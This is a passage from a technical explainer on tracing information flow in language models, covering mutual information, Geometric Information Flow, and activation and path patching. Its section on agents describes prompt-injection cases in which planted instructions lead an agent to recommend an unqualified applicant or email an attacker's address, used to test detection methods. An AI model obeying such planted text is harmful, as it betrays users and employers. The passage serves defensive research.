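The same method traced a relay in the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Information about "state" moved to the word "containing", and a later head matched "containing" with "Dallas". Each trace applies to only one prompt. The circuit for the names task changed with the order of the names in GPT-2, and with small changes in wording in Pythia-160M. Automatically written descriptions of the signals did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the much larger Gemma-2 2B. For most edges in Gemma, the trace shows which component made a head attend, but nobody can yet say what that component communicated.

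## Measuring flow with gradients and mutual information

A gradient, computed by automatic differentiation, measures how the output responds to a small change at the source through all heads, layers and relays together. Opposite contributions cancel in a gradient as they do in the model, so it avoids the inflated worst-case gains of the taint recursion. It also includes the effects of keys, queries and state-space decay without a separate rule for each. But it doesn't show which route the influence took. To measure the influence in bits, researchers have turned to quantitative information flow, the branch of information-flow control that measures how much information leaks.

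### Counting bits

Since useful programs can't avoid every leak, *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) argues for measuring how much they leak and deciding whether that is acceptable. If a password checker guards a random four-digit PIN, an attacker starts with 13.3 bits of uncertainty, and one guess removes about 0.0015 bits on average. This leak is tolerable if the checker allows three guesses, but not if it allows 10,000.

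The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, and the leak is the part of it that the output removes:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

If $X$ is a program's secret and $Y$ is its output, their mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the program leaks. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the example of a program that copies the last five bits of a random 32-bit secret into its output. This program leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. For a deterministic program, a leak of zero is the same as noninterference.

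In the six-line café program, suppose Anna's train leaves at one of eight equally likely times, every ten minutes from 9:00 to 10:10. The departure time holds three bits of information. The program prints 1 for the first four trains and 0 for the rest, so it leaks one bit. A version that printed `arrival` would leak all three.

Mutual information is an average, so it is better suited to a channel used many times than to an attacker who sees a single output, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out. The Aarhus University slides reproduce Smith's comparison between the program that leaks 5 of 32 bits and one that prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The second program leaks only about 4.2 bits on average, yet it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. After seeing the first program's output, an attacker still has only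 one chance in 134 million of guessing the secret. Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of guessing correctly in one try, and by that measure the second program leaks about 29 bits. When researchers compute averages like these for language models, a low value can likewise hide a rare but complete leak.

### Geometric Information Flow

To apply this measure to a prompt, a tracer would need a probability for every text that could have stood in the source's place. Štorek and colleagues avoid this by defining local flow with random noise. In their method, Geometric Information Flow or GIF, the noise is a Gaussian vector $U$ with variance $\tau$ in every coordinate of the source's embeddings. Let $\pi(U)$ be the next-token probabilities with the noise, $\bar\pi$ their average over all noise, and $Y$ the next token. The flow is

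$$I(U;Y) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(U)\,\Vert\,\bar\pi)\big]$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Nobody can compute $\bar\pi$ exactly for a large model, because it averages over infinitely many runs. GIF approximates the effect of a small noise vector $u$ in three steps:

1. The Jacobian $J$, a matrix of derivatives, gives the change in the last position's final vector as $Ju$.
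2. The output matrix $W$ turns this into a change in the token scores, $WJu$.
3. The Fisher information $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ holds the probabilities without noise, shows how much a change in scores matters. A small change $\delta$ in the scores shifts the probabilities by a divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$.

Putting the steps together gives

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi(u)\,\Vert\,p) \approx \tfrac12\, u^\top M u$$

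The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $M$ measure how strongly the output responds to changes along different directions in the source's embeddings. GIF summarizes them in two scores:

$$\text{influence} = \mathrm{tr}\,M = \sum_i \lambda_i, \qquad \text{capacity} = \tfrac12\log\det(I+\tau M) = \tfrac12\sum_i\log(1+\tau\lambda_i)$$

Capacity, the official measure, is the exact mutual information of a simpler channel that multiplies the noise by a fixed matrix and then adds its own Gaussian noise. Influence takes less compute to estimate, and $\tau/2$ times the influence is an upper bound on the capacity. With eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $\tau = 1$, the capacity is 1.5 bits and the influence bound is 2.9 bits. With the same eigenvalues and $\tau = 0.01$, the capacity and the bound differ by just over 1%.

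In the hiring example, the agent recommends the unqualified applicant at $200,000. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the system prompt containing the employer's criteria, and 16 from everything else. A policy could block the recommendation because untrusted text contributed most to it.

These figures are more useful for comparison than as absolute amounts, because capacity keeps growing with $\tau$, whereas one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. A span's influence is the sum of its tokens' influences, so a long document can also get a high score from many tokens that each have little influence.

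### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues call a measure locally sound if

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. As the noise vanishes, the measure may overstate the flow but can't understate it by more than that error. The proof first replaces the unknown average $\bar\pi$ with the known probabilities $p$. This can only raise the average divergence, because $\bar\pi$ is the choice that makes it smallest. Averaging the quadratic approximation over the noise then gives $\tau/2$ times the influence, plus $o(\tau)$. Finally, capacity replaces this quantity, at a cost of at most $\tau^2/4$ times the square of the influence.

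The main assumption is that, close to the recorded input, the error of the linear prediction $Ju$ is at most a constant times $\lVert u\rVert^2$. The proof works for any value of this constant, so it doesn't determine how small the noise has to be for a particular model.

Lean has checked all of these steps, but the Lean development assumes without proof, relying on earlier work, that the estimator that makes GIF practical to compute is accurate.

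That estimator is necessary because computing $J$ exactly takes one backward pass for every coordinate of the final vector. For a single output token, this means 2,880 passes in GPT-OSS 120B and 5,376 in Gemma 4 31B. But influence needs only the trace of $M$, and for a random vector $z$ with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\mathrm{tr}\,M = \mathbb{E}\big[z^\top M z\big]$$

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) has trace 3. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 5 and 1, which average to 3. To apply $M$ to a probe, GIF computes the model's directional derivative along the probe in a forward pass, multiplies the result by $W$, $F$ and $W^\top$, and sends it back through the model in one backward pass, without constructing $J$ or $M$.

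GIF uses a refined version called Hutch++, whose error bound implies that 181 probes are enough to get within 10% of the true influence with 95% probability. Ranking the source tokens takes far fewer. On 150 tokens from an agent's tool calls, the smallest setting ranked the sources almost as the exact calculation did (a rank correlation of 0.957), and a setting eight times larger reached 0.986. The estimated sizes of the influences were less accurate, with a relative error of 36% even at the largest setting, so the order of the sources is more reliable than any estimate of how many bits flowed.

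### How GIF performed on AI agents

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on recorded runs of agents built on six open models: Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Two benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, plant hostile instructions in what the agent reads. A third, AgentDAM, tests whether a web agent reveals private information unnecessarily.

For each tool call or other action, they took the source tokens with the highest scores and computed what share belonged to a planted instruction or to private data. A good method should find a larger share in runs with a violation. The table gives the probability that a random run with a violation scores above a random run without one, averaged over the six models, where 0.5 is chance level. In each cell, the first figure uses the top 10 tokens and the second uses the top 50.

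| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Gradient of the output token's score | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| RTBAS, which uses attention | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.57 |

GIF did much better than attention on average, though with Gemma on AgentDojo, RTBAS scored higher using the top 50 tokens (0.94 against 0.80). The plain gradient came within three points of GIF on every test. Most of the success on these tests therefore seems to come from differentiating the model, and the information theory adds little to the ranking.

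They also had GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, pick out the influential tokens on a sample of runs. GIF scored about 11% higher on average and cost $16 instead of $148, although GPT-5.5 did better on the Gemma runs.

An agent has to use the documents it retrieves, so a large flow isn't necessarily harmful. In another test, a language model judged each action after seeing only the one to three most influential spans. It performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the whole run. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing it a single span took about a third of the tokens. With three spans, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

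GIF can also detect flows that a pass-or-fail check misses. In one AgentDojo run, the agent sent an email to the attacker's address but with the wrong content, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the address to the planted instruction.

GIF needs access to a model's weights, which closed models don't offer, so the researchers used Qwen 3 0.6B to compute the scores for AgentDojo runs that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B had produced. The judge's F1 score changed by at most 0.7 points, even though GPT-OSS 120B is 200 times larger and comes from another company. This is convenient for filtering attacks, but it is a reason for caution when tracing hidden state. If a much smaller model gives nearly the same result, the scores probably reflect how the texts relate to each other more than the larger model's particular computation. The soundness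 proof would also apply only to the small model.

### Do small changes predict large ones?

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they often do. The paper uses the same matrix $M$ for one token at a time and shows that its trace is proportional to the average change in the next-token probabilities under small random noise. To save computation, it keeps only the direction in the final vector that affects the probabilities most, which takes a single backward pass.

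They then ranked the tokens of 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20% with zeros, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Zeroing an embedding is a large change, so this tests whether local scores also identify tokens that matter under large changes. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, their combined score for Llama 3.2 3B was −1.17, compared with −1.12 for an older gradient method and −0.23 for random tokens. One of their measures significantly beat the best established method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were usually small, and on translations by Gemma 3 4B an older method, Integrated Gradients, did significantly better.

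These are averages over ordinary text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat the network as linear around the recorded input, and that attention sinks can raise the scores of early tokens.

### When the model is certain

The main objection to GIF comes from Xu and colleagues, who prove that its signal fades as the model becomes confident, even if the source decides the answer. If the model gives its output token probability $p_y$, and $J_z$ is the Jacobian from the source's embeddings $x_S$ to the token scores, then

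$$\lVert \nabla_{x_S} \log p_y \rVert \le \sqrt2\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert J_z\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(J_z^\top F J_z) \le 2\,(1-p_{\max})\,\lVert J_z\rVert_F^2$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest token probability. Both limits go to zero as the model approaches certainty.

Replacing the factor of 20 in the two-token version of the café prompt with a variable scale $\beta$ shows the signal fading. "No" then has the score $\beta u$, where $u$ is 1 for Anna's 9:40 train and −1 for the 9:20 train, as before. The probability of "No" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta u})$, the slope of its logarithm is $\beta(1-p)$, and the influence is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$.

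| Scale $\beta$ | Probability of "No" at $u=1$ | Slope | Influence | Answer at $u=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Yes |

The train determines the answer in every row, most reliably in the last row, where the measured flow is smallest. If she were equally likely to take either train, the answer at $\beta = 20$ would provide almost one bit of information about which one she took.

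Local soundness still holds in this example because it applies only as the noise vanishes. At a fixed noise level, the capacity can be far below the mutual information it is supposed to bound from above. With $\beta = 20$ and $\tau = 1$, the noise pushes $u$ below zero about 16% of the time, which usually flips the answer. The true mutual information is about 0.57 bits, but the capacity is $6 \times 10^{-7}$ bits, about a million times too small.

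GIF does well on agents despite this, probably in part because its evaluation ranked sources for the same output. With two possible tokens, the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the influence of every source equally, so certainty shrinks all the influence scores without changing their order. This shrinkage becomes a problem when a tracer applies one cutoff to many prompts, as Xu and colleagues did in a comparison where GIF fell well behind on the most confident outputs. The gradient of a token's raw score avoids the factor and would be 20 in the last row. But a change that raises every token's raw score equally affects that gradient without changing any probability, so the gradient isn't a measure of information.

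### Longer outputs and whole-word changes

GIF's next-token measure, like any trace with a single token as its sink, can miss a source that mainly affects other tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore summed GIF's influence over the first 32 output positions, which made it more accurate on every model they tested. The sum helps if the source affects a later, less certain token, but it can't help with a one-word answer. If every token were as certain as "No" in the last row of the table, the total influence over 32 tokens would be only $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$.

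Adding up positions also doesn't make the changes at the source any larger. Replacing "9:40" with "9:20" may move the embeddings much farther than the noise does. If the replacement is 20 times as large as the noise, the linear prediction grows 20-fold, but the error that GIF's assumption allows grows 400-fold. The noise also points in random directions, so in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the direction from one word to another receives on average 1/4,096 of a token's noise. The average therefore gives little information about that particular change.

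Integrated Gradients deals with both problems by adding up gradients along a straight line between two inputs. Along the line from the 9:20 train to the 9:40 train, the slopes in the two-token model add up to 20, which equals the rise in the log-probability of "No". The result depends on the chosen replacement, as any causal comparison does, and most points on the line don't correspond to real words. Someone who has already picked a replacement can get the same total without gradients by running the model on both inputs.

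## Testing routes with path patching

Running the café prompt with two departure times shows that the time affects the answer, but not where the model stored it or which later position read it. To find out, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace part of its internal state with the state from the other run, and check whether the answer changes. Attention weights, taint and gradients can suggest a route, and this intervention tests whether the route affects the answer.

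### Activation patching

The basic version of patching is activation patching. The tracer records a clean run with the 9:40 train, where the answer is "No", and a corrupted run with the 9:20 train, where the answer is "Yes". The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The tracer then copies one vector from one run into the other, and the model recomputes everything that depends on that vector.

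The usual measure is the logit difference, the raw score of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose "No" minus "Yes" is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If copying the clean vector at the end of Anna's first sentence into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.5, the patch restores 5.5 of the 7 points, or 79%.

That patch adds information to a run that lacked it. Copying a corrupted vector into the clean run removes information instead. The two directions can disagree when the answer depends on two positions:

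| How the answer uses the two positions | Adding one clean state to the corrupted run | Removing one clean state from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Restores the answer | Changes nothing |
| It needs both | Changes nothing | Breaks the answer |

A tracer who only removes states will miss spare copies, and one who only adds them will miss parts that work together.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment measures. Replacing 9:40 with 9:20 keeps a departure time in the sentence, so it tests for information about which time it was. Replacing 9:40 with random noise would also disrupt any part of the model that only recognizes times. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) compared the two approaches on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small continued with a number 88.1%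 of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head the state for a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognize that it has read a number, regardless of which number it is.

The logit difference measures only the gap between two answers, so it ignores anything that raises both equally. It also doesn't flatten out as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. But it misses effects on every other token. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use it in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, but note that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the corrupted prompt, partly defines the task.

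### Changing a single path

Activation patching shows that a vector matters but not how its influence reached the answer, because the change spreads through every later layer and position. Path patching limits the change to chosen paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it for a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, such as the query, key or value input of a later head:

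1. Run the original prompt and the alternative prompt, and record the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the alternative prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Recompute the feed-forward blocks and normalization.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after it respond normally.
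5. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through feed-forward blocks stay open, so a "direct" path in this sense may still involve several steps of computation.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They make a separate copy of the input for each path, so that they can change one copy and leave the rest alone. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and residual connections around both:

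$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$$

With one copy of the input per path, this becomes

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3)+x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square its input. If the original input is 1, the output is $9+2+1=12$. Setting only $x_3$ to an alternative input of 0 gives $1+2+1=4$, so the path through both layers accounts for a change of 8. Patching the whole output of $f_0$ sets both $x_1$ and $x_3$ to 0 and gives 2, a change of 10. The remaining 2 comes from the direct path from $f_0$ to the output.

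Path patching lets a researcher test the precise hypothesis that a certain set of paths is enough to explain a behavior. The researcher gives every other path the alternative input and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase by finding what followed the current word when it appeared earlier. In a two-layer model, the textbook account of these heads explained only 28.2% of their effect. Adding paths from neighboring tokens, and paths that let one head favor any word already in the text, raised this to 73.5%.

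### How GPT-2 stores and retrieves a repeated name

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and output the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A gap that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. Their alternative prompts used three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

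"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", working backward from the answer. Patching the paths from each head to the output at the final "to" identified three Name Mover Heads, which copy a name into the answer. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to "Mary". Patching the paths into their queries identified four S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name. The S-Inhibition Heads also act at the final "to", and they gave an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Patching the paths into their values identified the heads that write the information they read from that position.

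| Position | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| "went", after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Detect the repetition and store a signal about it |
| Final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Retrieve the signal and change the Name Movers' queries |
| Final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name |

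The model therefore stores intermediate state at the second "John". Heads in layers 0 to 6 write a signal there that the name is a duplicate, which is not stated in the text. Heads in layers 7 and 8, operating at the end of the sentence, then retrieve that signal.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the signal contains by replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names or a different word order. Reversing the information about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the information about the position of that name's first occurrence lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The stored signal is therefore mostly a pointer, like the address that Wu and Shomali found in their box-swapping prompts. It is also an implicit flow, because the first "John" affects the answer by changing which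 name the later heads read. A trace that followed only copied values would attribute the answer to "Mary" alone.

The circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences without a repeated name, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They didn't examine the feed-forward blocks in detail, although the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

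### Separating keys from values, and cutting reads

Patching can also test a position's key and value separately. Take the head with values 10, 1 and 4 and scaled scores 2, 0 and 0. Suppose that in the alternative run, the first position's value is 2 and its score is 0.

| Change at the first position | Attention weights | Head's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 8.4 |
| Alternative value only | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 2.1 |
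| Alternative key only | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 5.0 |
| Both | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.3 |
| Read cut | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |

The value patch lowers the sum by 6.3 and the key patch by 3.4, but together they lower it by only 6.1. When the head attends less to the first position, the value there matters less, so the two effects don't simply add.

The last row is attention knockout, which needs no second prompt. The tracer sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the read's weight becomes exactly zero. But the softmax moves the lost weight to other positions, so the result combines the effects of removing one read and strengthening others.

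Knockout is useful for telling a direct read from a relay. In the café prompt, a tracer could block the last position from reading "9:40" in every layer. If the answer stayed "No", the model might have read the arrival time from another position, such as the end of the sentence. Blocking that read too would test this. If the answer still didn't change, the arrival time might be reaching the last position through other relays. Blocking every relay requires cutting all reads of "9:40" by later positions.

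### Why positions matter

Wang and colleagues could identify the relay because they tracked positions by hand. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that this causes. First, if a connection scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero, so the method misses an important connection. Second, a connection that scores 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions.

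They measured both errors on the names task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they repeated the ranking on different samples. Adding scores over positions, instead of taking each connection's largest score, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% on different samples.

Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each connection at each position. Whenever an attention head at one position reads from another, the method computes separate scores for the key, the query and the value. For each score, it replaces that vector, recalculates the head's output, and uses a gradient to estimate how the new output would affect the answer.

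Averaging such scores over many prompts is difficult when the prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore divided each prompt into spans with the same roles, such as "subject" or "starting year", and averaged the scores within each role. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet define the spans and assign tokens to them, with hints about which tokens had large gradients. The resulting circuits were about as accurate as those based on human-defined spans. The roles must come in the same order in every prompt, so they split the names task into two datasets, one for each order of the names.

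In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, position-aware circuits could be much smaller than ordinary ones and still predict the same next token as the full model. On a task about years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. But on prompts where Llama gave a gender-biased answer, some small circuits often gave the unbiased one, and the bias returned only as the circuits grew. Someone who inspected one of these small circuits might wrongly conclude that the model was unbiased.

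### Following one path to the output

In Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, only the part of the path between sender and receiver is isolated. After the receiver, the change spreads along every route to the answer. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, keep it on one path all the way. They work out how the first component's output changes, feed only that change into the next component, and repeat:

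$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

Here $x_b$ is the normal input of component $b$, and $\Delta_a$ is the change from the component before it. In the two-layer example, removing the path through both layers gives $\Delta_0 = -2$ and then $\Delta_1 = (3-2)^2 - 3^2 = -8$. The output falls from 12 to 4, which matches the result from using separate copies of the input.

A transformer has too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the output and extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path's effect is no larger than that of the partial path it extends. If two extensions of a partial path had large opposite effects, the partial path's own effect could fall below the threshold, and the search would miss both. On the names task, the search found 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit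 but only 47.6% of the connections.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Patching thousands of components one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all of their effects together, using a gradient from one backward pass:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (z' - z)^\top \nabla_z M$$

where $z$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $z'$ is its activation on the alternative prompt, and $M$ is the logit difference. The estimate is exact if the model responds linearly to the patch, but attention often does not.

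*AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of false negative, one of which occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of a head's weight is on one position. For the two-position head from the discussion of taint, the estimated effect of changing $u$ from −1 to 1 is only $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, but the output changes by 2. Recomputing the softmax with the patched key or query, and using the gradient only for the steps after it, fixes this. Haklay and colleagues' method does the same for each read.

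In the other kind of false negative, a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in the gradient can make the total look negligible. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass disrupts this cancellation and reveals such components. *AtP* also proposes checking for remaining false negatives by running exact patching on random groups of low-scoring components and using the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects still missed.

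More recent work aims to use exact patching only where it helps. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the estimation error on GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) computes a reliability score for each estimate and corrects only the suspect ones, using second derivatives to account for curvature.

This takes far fewer passes. The table shows the number needed for one pair of prompts, given that the sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads.

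| Method | What it tests | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Each head at each position (2,016 cases) | 2,018 forward |
| Path patching | Each head at the last position, to one receiver (144 cases) | 290 forward |
| Exact patching of connections | Every connection at every position (about 500,000 cases) | About 500,000 forward |
| Attribution patching | All connections together | 2 forward, 1 backward |
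| Attribution patching with gradients averaged over 5 inputs | All connections together | About 5 forward, 5 backward |

At 100 passes per second, patching every connection exactly would take about 80 minutes for one pair of prompts and nearly a month for 500 pairs. Llama 3 8B has an average of 25.7 million connections per prompt on the same task. Exact patching is therefore practical only for a short list of connections that a faster method has selected.

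### Results on the MIB benchmark

MIB compares circuit-finding methods by testing the circuits they produce. It replaces everything outside a circuit with values from an alternative prompt and measures the remaining logit difference $m$. Faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

so 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. MIB calculates this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upward, and derives two scores. CMD is the average distance of $f$ from 1, so lower is better. CPR is the average of $f$ itself, and higher is better.

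The table shows the benchmark's leaderboard results on the names task, as reported by Brunello and colleagues and by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. That competition drew eight new circuit-finding methods.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
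| Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Isolated paths (Brunello and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| Filtering out connections with inconsistent scores | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
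| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because they leave out components that work against that answer. CMD is therefore better for tracing, which aims to find everything that had an effect. Measured by CMD, averaging the gradients makes a large difference on Qwen, and the newest methods add little. Brunello and colleagues suspect their method does badly on Qwen because its search covers too few paths in a deeper model.

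Exact patching of connections also does badly on Qwen, even though it measures each effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and tested how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best attribution method scored 0.81, a random ranking 0.44 and exact patching 0.28.

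Circuits leave more of the model's behavior unexplained on harder tasks. On difficult school science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the best CMD in the competition report was 0.18. MIB's circuits also don't distinguish between positions, so a method can score well by finding the right heads without finding where the model stored anything.

### Spare copies, backup heads and unnatural states

Suppose the model stores 12:10 at the end of the first sentence and again at "noon". Removing either copy alone leaves the answer at "No", so testing them one at a time shows no effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a similar case in which five identical heads take a majority vote. Any three of them determine the result, so a hypothesis that omits the other two passes the test perfectly.

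Adding information helps here, because restoring either copy of 12:10 in the corrupted run brings back the "No". Removing several components at once also helps, but Wang and colleagues' 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets. They looked for sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, which would mean the circuit was missing something. Random sets showed no large differences. A step-by-step search for the largest difference found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it retained 87% of the model's performance.

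Backup components cause a different problem because they become important only after other components are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads began copying the name, and heads that normally reduce the logit difference reduced it less. The researchers guessed that this backup behavior comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they did not test the idea.

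Path patching avoids much of this problem by holding the other heads at their original outputs, so they can't compensate before the change reaches the receiver. Researchers first found the Name Movers this way. The result shows what a path carried in the recorded run, not whether the model could have done the task without it. Explaining an answer requires the first kind of information, but anyone who wants to prevent the behavior by disabling a head also needs to know about the backup heads.

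Patching may also create states that the model never produces by itself. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, since later layers may rely on its usual average. Taking the replacement from a real run ensures that the component can produce that value, but the value may still conflict with the rest of the state. For example, one position may hold the arrival time for the 9:20 train while the rest of the cache describes the 9:40 train. If the answer changes, the model may have used the patched time, or the contradiction may have disrupted its computation. A tracer can check by patching from a run with a third departure time that also gets Anna there after noon. The contradiction remains, but the answer should stay "No" if the model uses the arrival time.

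### From tested pairs to all pairs

Even a well-designed patch tests only the prompts it is run on. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where GPT-2 would fail. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead had no such effect. The prediction held, but the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover.

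Noninterference also compares two runs, but it requires equal outputs for every possible pair, so it doesn't depend on which prompts are chosen. The strictest form of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test is similar. If the hypothesis is that no path from the source matters, the test replaces the source completely and requires the output to stay the same. They found exact equality too strict for real networks, even on a limited set of prompts, and used the average change instead.

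Like average leakage, an average change can hide rare failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest change when rare failures matter, but that still covers only the tested pairs. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs show no change in the answer, a tracer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs drawn in the same way would change it. This bound doesn't apply to a pair that an attacker picks. With a three-token source and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ possible replacements in a single prompt.

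Testing each route separately would not establish noninterference either, even if a tracer could try every pair. If two routes carry redundant copies of the arrival time, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both flips the answer. Conversely, if two routes make equal and opposite contributions, changing one alters the output, but replacing the source changes both and leaves the output unchanged.

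## Telling stored state from the state that is retrieved

Patching can show that a position affects the answer without showing what the position holds. Suppose a researcher suspects that the model stores Anna's arrival time, 12:10, at the full stop after her journey time. The arrival time must then be decodable there, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the vector at that position, and later positions must use the arrival time by reading it from there. The vector may contain 12:10 without any later position using it, or patching the vector may change the answer because it holds something else, such as a pointer to "9:40".

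### Linear probes and their controls

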